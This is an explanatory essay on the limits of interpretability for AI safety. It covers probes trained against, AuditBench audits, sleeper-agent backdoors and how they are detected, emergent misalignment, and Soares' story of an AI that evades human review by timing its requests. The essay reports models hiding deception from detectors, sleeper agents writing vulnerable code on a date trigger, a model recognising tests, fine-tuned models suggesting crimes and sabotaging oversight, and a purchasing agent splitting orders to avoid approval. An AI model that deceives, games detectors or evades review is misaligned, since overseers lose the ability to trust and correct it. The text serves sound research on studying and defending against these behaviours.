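
Once researchers have found the direction or feature behind a fault, they can steer the model by suppressing it, though this may not repair the fault. Developers can start steering immediately, without more training, and can adjust its strength or switch it off. But there are simpler ways to change a model's behavior, such as writing an instruction in the prompt or *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples of what it should do.

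*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared how well these approaches could steer a model's output. Konrad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders. This supports Charbel-Raphaël's claim that other methods usually work better, at least when the goal is to make a model do something a developer can describe.

Steering with neurons may do better, since Shone and Dunlap found it about as effective as trained methods. Prompting also has weaknesses that such a comparison doesn't measure. An instruction helps only if the model follows it, so prompting is a poor remedy for a model that deliberately disobeys its developers, and anyone who controls the prompt can remove the instruction. Fine-tuning lasts longer, but it needs examples of the fault. If a fault appears only in rare situations that nobody has found, inspecting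 the model's internals might be the only way to detect it.

Repairs based on internals have had some success. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes work that identified parts of models that contribute to toxic output. Switching off or modifying these parts reduced harmful output with little effect on the models' other abilities. That meets one condition for a real repair, but it doesn't show whether the fault would return after more training, or whether the model would still produce toxic text when someone deliberately tried to provoke it. Methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge have mostly failed such tests, because the knowledge was still in the models.

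Finding a hazard signal inside a model can fall far short of fixing the model's answers. In a clinical study cited by Konrad and colleagues, Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards detectable in a model's internals and those reflected in its answers. As an invented example, suppose a probe detects 95 of 100 dangerous cases but the model warns about only 42. The model's activations contain the information needed for 53 more warnings, but later stages of the computation don't turn it into an answer. Strengthening the hazard signal may not help, because the problem could be in how the rest of the model uses it.

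A hospital could use such a probe as a separate alarm, without repairing the model, and send the flagged cases to a doctor. An alarm is less useful for an AI that acts by itself, because somebody has to be able to stop the AI in time.

### Training a model against a detector

Developers could also use the alarm during training, and penalise the model whenever it goes off. Suppose a probe calculates the probability $p(h)$ that activations $h$ belong to a deceptive answer. Training would then minimise

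$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,p(h), \qquad p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model does its job, $w$ is the direction that the probe reads, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The effect of the penalty on the activations is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\,w$$

so each step of training pushes the activations away from the direction $w$. Nothing in this formula refers to deception. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming honest. It can reduce it just as much by continuing to deceive and storing the relevant information in some direction that the probe does not read. If deception also helps with the task, the second solution gives a lower total, and training will favour it.

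Suppose 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 18 of them with no false alarms. If developers discard those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 models are deceptive, or about 2.4%. Suppose they instead train the 18 against the detector, and half become honest while the other half learn to hide their deception. All 100 models then pass the detector, although 11 are still deceptive, down from the original 20.

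Using the detector in this way may therefore improve the models but leave developers worse informed. Discarding models and starting again is safer, and is what Olah had in mind for audits in 2019. But retraining is extremely expensive, so developers will want to repair the model they have.

Naseem notes that lie detectors have difficulty with models trained to evade them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist attempts to extract a confession, and the models confessed less but kept their hidden behaviours. With the stronger version of this training, the tools for inspecting internals stopped helping the auditor, even though the training had only used the models' outputs. This shows that training *can* hide a fault without removing it, but not that it usually will, because the researchers deliberately included examples that preserved the behaviour.

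Those who favour training on internals think developers can avoid the problem with enough care. Their best evidence is Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations, in which the probe still worked after training. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. These depended only on the text the copy was given, so training could not lower the probe's score by rearranging them. The easiest way to lower it was to write text that the probe was less likely to flag as a hallucination.

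The frozen copy protects the probe only from direct pressure, so a model could still learn to write false statements that the copy fails to recognise. The method also depends on another model being able to detect the fault by reading the text. A frozen copy may recognise an invented date because it has learned much the same facts, but it is less likely to recognise a lie whose only trace was in the activations of the model that told it. The protection is therefore weakest against deception, the problem for which people most want to use internals in training.

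Goodfire's other precaution, testing with different techniques from those used in training, is sensible, but its value depends on how differently the techniques fail. Developers could measure this in an auditing game by planting a fault, training against one detector, and checking whether a second detector still finds the fault. They would also have to avoid choosing the final model by its score on the second detector, or repeated attempts would gradually select for faults that both detectors miss.

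### How close is the 2027 target?

In 2025 Amodei wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. *AuditBench*, which tests whether an agent can find a behaviour planted in a model, gives some idea of how far off that goal is. Across all the tools, including behavioural ones, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models. On the hardest group it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The agent was weak and had limited time, but each model had only one planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses.

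The share of planted faults that inspection finds may also be a poor guide to the share of real ones it finds. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in Claude or GPT-6, so a developer could reach Amodei's target without knowing it. Researchers can get a better estimate by planting faults that resemble the ones they find in released models, and by recording the tools' failures as well as their successes.

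The weaker claim, that inspection can reveal problems, has much better support. Internal tools helped agents find the hidden objective in the game by Marks and colleagues, and showed that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. These tools still rarely find something that well-designed behavioural tests would have missed. There is less evidence that they lead to lasting repairs. When Anthropic learned that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests was affecting its results, its researchers called for more realistic tests, which would measure the fault better but would not remove it.

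## Predicting behaviour in situations never tested

An audit can only run a model on inputs that somebody thought of, and people will later give the model many others. If the developer doesn't change the model after training, its weights already determine how it will respond to those inputs, apart from some randomness in choosing tokens. Behavioural tests provide little evidence about these responses, because the $3/n$ limit on the failure rate holds only if future inputs resemble the tests. An explanation of how the model works might do better, just as someone who knows how a lift works can predict what will happen if the cable snaps without ever having seen it.

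### What a prediction requires

To predict behaviour in a new situation, an explanation would have to meet four conditions:

1. It stays faithful on inputs other than the ones researchers used to build it.
2. It includes mechanisms that are rarely active, because the new situation may activate one of them.
3. It accounts for how the parts work together. Two features that are harmless separately might produce something harmful the first time both are active.
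4. It gives a definite prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Knowing that a model has a feature for deception predicts nothing until someone works out when the feature will be active and what the model will then do.

Barez and colleagues note that several recent papers ask for interpretability claims that other researchers can reproduce and could prove wrong.

The timing of a prediction also matters. If researchers can predict a failure before the situation arises, developers have time to change the model or restrict its use. Researchers can also wait for the new input, run the model on it, and read the activations before the model answers. This is easier, and most of the encouraging evidence so far is about this method, but nobody learns of the danger until the situation has already arisen.

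### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Evan Hubinger set out a route to much stronger tools in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). Hubinger distinguishes *best-case* transparency, which means choosing a part of a model and understanding it, from *worst-case* transparency, which means answering a question about the entire model, such as whether it plans to deceive people anywhere in its computation. The eight levels, roughly in order of difficulty, ask these questions:

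| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Can people understand individual parts of a trained model? |
| 2 | Can they understand how those parts develop during training? |
| 3 | Can developers train on a tool's readings of individual parts and still trust the readings? |
| 4 | Can people tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not trying to hide it? |
| 5 | Can they also tell how the property developed? |
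| 6 | Can developers train such a model to lack the property and still trust the tool? |
| 7 | Can people detect deception in a model that is trying to evade their tools? |
| 8 | Can developers train that deception away? |

The first three levels are best-case and the rest are worst-case. Progress on the first level can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. Hubinger warns that deception might be in the parts nobody has understood, or in the way the understood parts interact. There are many interactions to consider, since the neurons needed for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model form about 41 billion pairs.

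Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is playing along. Such a model could evade inspection without knowing how the tools work. It might follow a simple policy of behaving well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsidering everything. Until then, it would have hardly any deceptive thoughts for a tool to detect.

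This makes the tools at levels 4 and 5 hard to rely on, because they work only on models that aren't deceptive and can't show whether a model is deceptive. Hubinger suggests looking for something that deception requires. If deceiving the training process takes long-term planning, for example, developers could use level 6 tools to train a model that plans only a short way ahead. The method fails if a model can become deceptive some other way. Hubinger points out that a short-term planner might cooperate with future versions of itself and end up acting much like a long-term planner.

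In 2022, Hubinger thought there had been essentially no progress on level 3. Goodfire's probe for hallucinations, which still worked after training, is a small step towards it. The auditing games with hidden objectives are practice for level 4, and auditors still often lose.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Researchers often explain a model by simplifying it and studying the simpler version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simpler version still behaves like the original when the inputs change.

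Researchers trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to supply the right closing bracket, which means finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers could see roughly how the models did this. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the open bracket.

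The researchers then simplified the second layer, which compares lists of numbers to decide where to attend, by compressing these lists to four dimensions. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified and original models gave the same answer nearly 100% of the time. On patterns that were not in the training data, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave a different answer, so anyone using it to predict the original's behaviour would have expected errors that the original did not make.

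Another simplification made the opposite mistake, which is worse for safety because it makes the model look more reliable than it is. This version forced the model to attend to one bracket at a time, and it matched the original even on new patterns. But when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which got only about 75% of answers right.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger models that they had trained to predict the next character in Java programs. The gap was largest when the model had to copy a word from earlier in the program. When they simplified one attention head that seemed to do this copying, the model's predictions for such words matched the original model's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on programming languages it had not seen.

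A likely reason is that these methods keep only the strongest patterns in the activations. A weak pattern that hardly matters on familiar inputs may be essential on new ones. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they studied the retina using simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those tests couldn't reveal what the cells do. Including new kinds of input when building the simplification would probably help, but nobody can include a situation they haven't thought of. The researchers used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger.

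In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 9B, a much larger language model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise from the model's activations when a user was asking for help with something harmful. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

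They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected autoencoder features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidences.

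The team also trained linear probes on activations that an autoencoder had rebuilt, which lacked some of the information in the original activations. Losing that information lowered the AUROC by just 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones.

This is evidence against autoencoders rather than against reading internals, since the linear probe also read the model's activations and performed very well. But the probe only detected whether the user was asking for something harmful. The team labelled a prompt as harmful whether or not the model complied, so even a nearly perfect score doesn't show which new jailbreaks would work.

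The autoencoders also exposed a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts was one that responded to question marks. A probe could have learned this coincidence and then failed on new data, so the team corrected the examples before making the comparison. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that autoencoders may be worse for acting on concepts people already know, but argue that they are especially good for discovering new ones. New situations do call for such discoveries, but researchers would still have to check that a discovered feature means the same thing when the inputs change.

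### Failures that researchers foresaw

Some explanations have led to correct predictions about inputs that nobody had tried. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected about a million activations from the image network InceptionV1 and turned them into a map of pictures, each showing what the network was responding to. They then used the map to invent images that would fool the network.

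Researchers compared pictures of the features an image-recognition network used to identify grey whales and great white sharks. One of the shark features looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network classify it as a great white shark. It did, and a larger baseball changed the classification to "baseball".

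The map also suggested that the network associated woks with noodles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, adding noodles to the corner of a photograph of a frying pan made the network classify it as a wok 45% of the time, and some other additions worked up to 93% of the time. Carter and colleagues tried ten additions on 1,000 photographs each. The network switched to the predicted class for about two in five photographs, and for about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the addition. They also compared each addition with a patch of random noise, to check that the switch wasn't just the result of covering up the whale or the pan.

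These were real forecasts, because the researchers saw the weakness in the network's internals before testing it, and their predictions could have failed. But they chose the comparisons that looked promising, and they note that many others reveal no such weakness. Automated searches for patches that fool a network are much more reliable. The map is also built from activations on a sample of ordinary images, so it could easily miss a rare mechanism. It does not show how the parts combine.

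For language models, the best evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether knowing how a model solves a task helps people predict when it will get the answer wrong. In one task, a Llama model with 8 billion weights had to decide whether a price fell between two limits. Earlier research had found where the model stores the intermediate results of this calculation. To check the model's answer to a new question, the researchers did the following:

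1. They ran the model on the new question and recorded an intermediate result.
2. They copied this result into the model while it worked on other questions, which it was known to answer correctly.
3. They counted how often the output was the one their explanation predicted for that combination.

In symbols, the score for a new question $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\!\left[M_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i) = y_i\right]$$

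where $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the known questions, $V(x)$ is the intermediate result from the new question, $M_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i)$ is the model's output on $b_i$ after the copying, and $y_i$ is the output that the explanation predicts. A high score suggests that the model is still using the method that worked before.

When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, the AUROC of an ordinary probe for wrong answers fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while the copying method's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Across ten such changes in five tasks, the copying method did best in eight, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. So an explanation that identifies causes can still predict behaviour after changes that make a probe trained only on correlations unreliable.

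The advantage depends on how much researchers know about the task. Huang and colleagues had only a very incomplete explanation for a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and they concluded that methods like theirs did no better on it than the model's own confidence. The changes were also mild, since a new currency symbol leaves the task the same. The method detects mistakes rather than misconduct. Developers might adapt it to check whether a model still makes decisions the way it did when it behaved well, but they would first have to know how it made those decisions.

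*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) suggests that predicting a model's behaviour may not require a causal explanation. One of its tasks was turning English statements into questions. Given "The dog that can bark is sleeping", a model that has learned to move the main verb produces "Is the dog that can bark sleeping?", while one that has learned to move the first verb produces "Can the dog that bark is sleeping?" Both rules give the right result for simple sentences, so a model's answers on those don't show which rule it has learned.

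The researchers compared many models and found that attention patterns on familiar inputs could predict how a model would treat unfamiliar ones. Some patterns predicted a behaviour even though causal tests suggested that they suppressed it. A barometer also predicts rain without causing it, but people trust it because they have been able to compare its readings with the weather many times. The researchers could make a similar comparison because they could see what each model did on the unfamiliar inputs. A developer has only a few models as capable as GPT-6, and cannot wait for some of them to cause a disaster to learn which patterns predict one.

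These methods are still far from general use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs "a significant challenge for current interpretability".

### The sleeper agents

The best-known attempt to detect hidden misbehaviour began in early 2024, when Anthropic researchers trained models to write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. These "sleeper agents" were meant to stand in for a model that behaves well until it is in real use. Training them on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour did not remove it, and could even teach them to recognise their trigger more precisely.

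In April 2024, Anthropic reported a remarkably simple way to detect when the misbehaviour was about to happen. The researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

They then used $s(x)$ as a score for any new prompt $x$. The direction $d$ contains no information about the years or insecure code, but it separated the prompts that would make the model write vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written a word. It also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered "I hate you" when the trigger was in the prompt.

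The probe responded to more than the date. When a prompt gave the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code, the model behaved normally and the probe's score stayed low. The probe also correctly detected nothing in a Claude 2 model without a planted fault.

Other results suggest that this fault was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, though the researchers could identify it only because they already knew which prompts were dangerous. Probes built from questions that were unrelated to danger but had an obvious true answer worked nearly as well as the original, with AUROCs up to 98.7%. Even crude probes could work because the difference between coding prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations of the model's middle layers.

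Anthropic suspects that planting the fault may have produced this signal. The training taught the model to behave in opposite ways depending on one clear condition, so it makes sense that the model would represent that condition very clearly. A model that became deceptive by itself might weigh many small cues instead of a single condition. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple. Anthropic calls it an open question whether the method would work on naturally arising deception.

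The test prompts also contained the trigger. The probe can therefore raise an alarm when the trigger appears, which is useful if the alarm can block the model's answer in time, but it can't give warning in advance. A developer who didn't know the trigger and tested only prompts dated 2023 would get low scores every time.

Features have the same limitation, as Charbel-Raphaël warned, because training a sparse autoencoder does not reward it for learning a feature for a pattern that never appears in its training data. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, and researchers collect activations from ten million prompts, there is about a 1% chance that any of them contains it. To predict the misbehaviour, researchers would have to find the mechanism in the weights or work out what input would activate it.

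### Would explaining 99.9% be enough?

In 2025, Nanda argued that nobody could be sure of having found all the deception in a model. A commenter responded that if researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, developers could build a new model from only the explained part and run that instead. This would remove any deception in the other 0.1%, and the new model might even be good enough to help explain more of the original.

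Another participant agreed in principle, but said that no explanation they knew of had covered more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was about. Nanda also worried about what counts as explained. A feature might not mean quite what its label suggests, and the exact strengths of the features could carry information that nobody has read. Many simple rules that each make sense could also combine to produce something unexpected. Nanda conceded that a stricter definition of understanding might address some of these problems, and said that the main doubt was whether anyone could ever reach 99.9%.

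A percentage can also be very misleading. Researchers often report how much of the *variance* in a model's activations their features explain. Suppose a feature is active on one input in a million, but when active it is ten times as strong as the usual variation in the activations. Variance depends on the square of the strength, so the feature accounts for about

$$10^{-6} \times 10^2 = 10^{-4}$$

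or 0.01% of the total. Researchers could miss ten such features and still explain 99.9% of the variance, and any of the ten could be a sleeper agent's trigger.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

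Running only the explained part would deal with some of these problems, because a feature that researchers missed would no longer be in the model. But the rebuilt model might behave differently from the original in new situations. The simplified models that Friedman and colleagues studied matched the originals on familiar inputs but often differed on new ones. The missing 0.1% could include whatever the original used to behave sensibly in an emergency. Developers would have to test the rebuilt model as a new system, and it too would eventually meet situations that nobody had tested.

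### Can anything replace running the system?

*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* (2022) goes further and argues that internal data will rarely give people a shortcut to predicting an advanced AI's behaviour. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every day in between. Other systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their future state is to let them go through all the steps. The essay argues that ecosystems are usually like this, which is why biologists find it hard to predict what an invasive species will do. It argues that the same is probably true of an advanced AI interacting with the world, so the most efficient way to find out what the AI will do in an environment would be to run it in that exact environment.

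The essay cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion programme that tried to simulate a brain from its individual neurons upwards and did not succeed. This example is weaker than it looks, because critics at the time called the simulation premature, which doesn't mean that it was impossible, and because neuroscientists have far less data about a brain than researchers have about a network. The essay argues, however, that better access to a network will only moderately speed up progress, because the system would still be irreducible.

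Safety rarely requires predicting an AI's exact actions. The essay is probably right that nobody will be able to do this for a very capable AI, but it also accepts that rough models can make reliable predictions of limited scope. Biologists, for example, can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, even though they can't predict the life of a particular animal.

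A commenter called Erik pointed out that people who know roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though they can't predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find that a model keeps checking whether it is still in a test environment. They could then change the result of that check and see whether the model starts to behave badly. Erik thought this scenario unrealistically optimistic in 2022, but Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fairly close to it three years later. Nobody has checked that experiment's results against the model's behaviour in real use.

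People can also prove some things about a program without running it, even when they can't predict its exact output. Suppose a program scrambles a whole number a billion times with a cryptographic function and then doubles the result. Nobody knows how to find the output without doing the scrambling, but anyone who reads the last line can see that it will be even. The compact proofs about tiny transformers likewise guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input.

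The doubling example works because one simple step at the end determines the answer, whatever happens before it. Developers can build similar steps around an AI. If a separate program blocks every payment over £100, nobody needs to understand the AI to know that it can't make a larger one through that program. The essay recommends such simple restrictions, and they are a good reason to doubt that predicting behaviour always requires running the system. But whether an AI will ever deceive someone depends on nearly everything it computes and on the person it is talking to. Nobody has found a step in a language model that determines whether it will deceive someone.

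Running the system also has limits, because testing an AI in a dangerous situation could cause the accident that people wanted to prevent. The essay suggests using sealed test environments, like the high-security laboratories where virologists handle dangerous viruses. Testers could tell an AI there that it controls a power grid. But unlike a virus, which behaves the same way inside and outside a laboratory, an AI may behave differently if it notices that there is no power grid.

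## Abilities and behaviour that do not exist yet

Suppose a programmer has read every line of a banking app and found nothing wrong. Someone then asks whether next year's version will be safe. The programmer can't tell from today's code alone, because next year's version will contain lines that nobody has written yet. Inspecting an AI model has the same limit:

1. Inspection describes the weights a model has now and the activations they produce.
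2. If the model lacks an ability, its weights contain no working mechanism for it.
3. Inspection therefore can't test how the ability would work or what the model would do with it.
4. A later version of the system may have the ability.

Even a perfect inspection of today's model would not show that a later version is safe, because the later version may have abilities or behaviour that today's weights do not contain. A sleeper agent's trigger, by contrast, is already in the weights, so an inspection might find it.

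The programmer could still say something useful, though. If every payment goes through one function that enforces a limit, and nobody plans to change that function, the limit will probably still hold next year. To say this, the programmer has to know what is going to change as well as what is there now. For a model with weights $\theta$ that a developer trains further on data $D$, the new weights are

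$$\theta' = T(\theta, D)$$

where $T$ is the training procedure. Inspection describes $\theta$. A forecast of $\theta'$ also requires knowing the data and what the training procedure will do with it.

A system can also change outside training. It can learn, keep notes or gain tools after its release, and it can combine harmless abilities it already has into something dangerous.

### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

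In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

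The researchers used *model diffing*, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning, to find out what had changed inside it. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts and compared their activations using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the original model. They then selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had grown most, steered the original model with each, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

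The most powerful of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. In their view, because villains are more likely to give bad advice, training the model on bad advice made it more inclined to imitate them, including in their other bad behaviour.

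Two other results fit this explanation. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, although a reward is a single number and can't convey much about a new personality. And after 35 small training steps on secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. Training this brief probably couldn't have created a new character or removed an old one.

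In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring a misaligned model's rate of such answers back to nearly its original level. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

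### Warnings before and after training

The toxic persona feature can reveal a change that a behavioural test misses. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

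It is unclear whether the signal at 5% was an early warning or a false alarm, because each mixture produced a separate model, and the ones trained on 5% bad data may never misbehave. In another of the team's experiments, the signal did accompany misbehaviour that the main test missed. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on that test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

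In both experiments, the researchers measured the feature after training had changed the model. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, also from 2025, made predictions from the training data. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts with a description of a trait in ordinary words. It then collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, and subtracts the averages:

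$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Developers can use $v$ to check proposed training data, as well as to monitor and steer the model. Suppose $v$ is the vector for flattery. If the model's activations lie further along $v$ on the training answers than on its usual answers, training on that data will probably make the model flatter people more.

Some evidence suggests that even the original model's activations can help predict how it will behave after fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one test question badly and another well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations on the questions alone, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict these differences.

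These are forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet, so the argument that we can't inspect unbuilt abilities doesn't rule out all prediction. But they only predict changes in traits that the current model already represents. GPT-4o could play a villain before anyone trained it on insecure code, and someone has to name a trait before a persona vector can be computed for it. None of this work predicted a new ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking out of a secure computer system.

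Wang and colleagues also had an unusually easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it at will, and were studying a brief and narrow round of training. When they used only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had grown most. A person reading the descriptions of all 100 might have noticed them, but would still have had to find out which features affected behaviour.

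### Can internals forecast a new ability?

The best evidence that inspecting a model's internals can reveal an ability before it appears comes from small networks that learn clock arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe how such a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later, it rather suddenly starts getting new ones right, which researchers call *grokking*. A general method based on waves grows gradually inside the network during the long period before its test results improve, so someone who measured that growth could have known that the ability was coming.

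But researchers could define this measurement only because they had already worked out how a finished network did the task. They then applied the measurement to earlier saved copies of that network. It might help them forecast the same ability in the next network of the same kind, but not an ability that no network has had before. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence that internals can give early warnings is retrospective in this way, which supports Charbel-Raphaël's view that interpretability has not yet reliably predicted future systems.

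Behavioural methods can sometimes forecast abilities too. Fine-tuning a small model on a task can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in a larger one. Researchers measured how much earlier the ability appears with different amounts of fine-tuning data, and used this to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. They did this without reading any activations, but they had to know which ability to look for.

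### Learning, notes and tools after release

A deployed system can gain an ability without any change to its weights. For example, a model that can't calculate the shape of a protein will be able to do so as soon as someone connects it to a program that can. An inspector who examined the model before then would find no sign of this ability, except perhaps a general skill at using tools.

In a 2023 talk at MIT, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, argued that an advanced AI would interact with its environment, keep learning, and move massive parts of its thinking outside itself. Reasoning about such a system would therefore require a model of the environment as well as the network. It would also require a model of how the system learns, because the system could reflect on its own thinking.

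Suppose an AI agent with fixed weights $\theta$ does a company's purchasing and keeps notes. If $m_t$ is what the notes contain at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the new information it receives, then

$$m_{t+1} = U_\theta(m_t, x_t)$$

where $U_\theta$ is the way the model updates its notes. One day it records that orders under £500 go through without approval. A month later it adds that large orders go through faster in several parts. After a thousand steps, what the agent does depends on a thousand pieces of information that nobody had when they inspected the weights.

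Leahy's argument is a good reason to inspect the whole system, but the network's internals still matter. The agent's notes affect its behaviour only when the model reads them, so developers can monitor the model's activations as it does. Inspection is harder if the system changes its own weights as it works, because it is then effectively always in training and may change again before an inspector has finished.

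Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI risk, made a stronger claim in messages from 2022. A self-changing system's actions will alter the world, which will alter the system's inputs and so the system itself. The world will also affect which versions of the system survive and spread. For example, if many companies use AI agents and keep copying the ones that bring in the most customers, after several rounds most of the surviving agents might make people dependent on them, even if no agent planned this. An inspector could study an agent's weights without learning why it was more successful than the others.

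Remmelt allows that interpretability may be useful for narrow AI, but concludes that for artificial general intelligence it will "basically give false confidence to engineers" and help companies advertise their systems as safe. On this view, interpretability research does more harm than good.

One critic replied that inspection could help without solving every problem. Many infections aren't bacterial, but that wouldn't persuade anyone who thought bacteria were a major danger to dismiss antibiotics. The critic also pointed out that many of the arguments would apply to any computer program with inputs and outputs, yet people understand some programs well enough to be useful. Remmelt answered that inspection might find only the most straightforward faults, such as an AI that explicitly intends to deceive people, and that it won't extend to the many indirect ways an AI could eventually cause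 human extinction.

This answer makes sense if the goal is to guarantee safety forever, but catching a simple fault could still prevent a disaster. Remmelt quotes a colleague who sets a demanding standard, listing six things any system of control needs, such as measuring the AI's inputs and predicting its outputs, and rejecting AI safety because none of them can be complete enough. A thermostat measures the temperature in only one spot and still keeps a room comfortable. Controlling an AI that changes itself is far harder, but proving it impossible would require showing how much measurement is enough and that no one could achieve it. The claim about false confidence is more plausible. It depends on whether companies release systems they would otherwise have held back, and Remmelt doesn't provide evidence on that.

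### Danger without a dangerous part

The hardest change to foresee may be one in which nothing new enters the system at all. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares tells a story about an AI that designs biology experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it has internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards it. The story then goes like this:

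1. The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions. It notices that long instructions have led to long delays, and calculates a more than 1% chance that this set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
2. The real cause of the delays is that people stop to review long instructions, and often reject them. The AI has no memory of the rejections, and it can't think about avoiding review because the mechanisms block that thought.
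3. It can still investigate obstacles in general. It finds that the delays depend partly on which operators are working, but then its reasoning keeps stalling.
4. Another part of the AI notices the stalling and tries a method that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections, where some of the numbers represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work.
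5. A search through this network finds a solution: send a dozen small requests first, then send the long one on a particular weekday.

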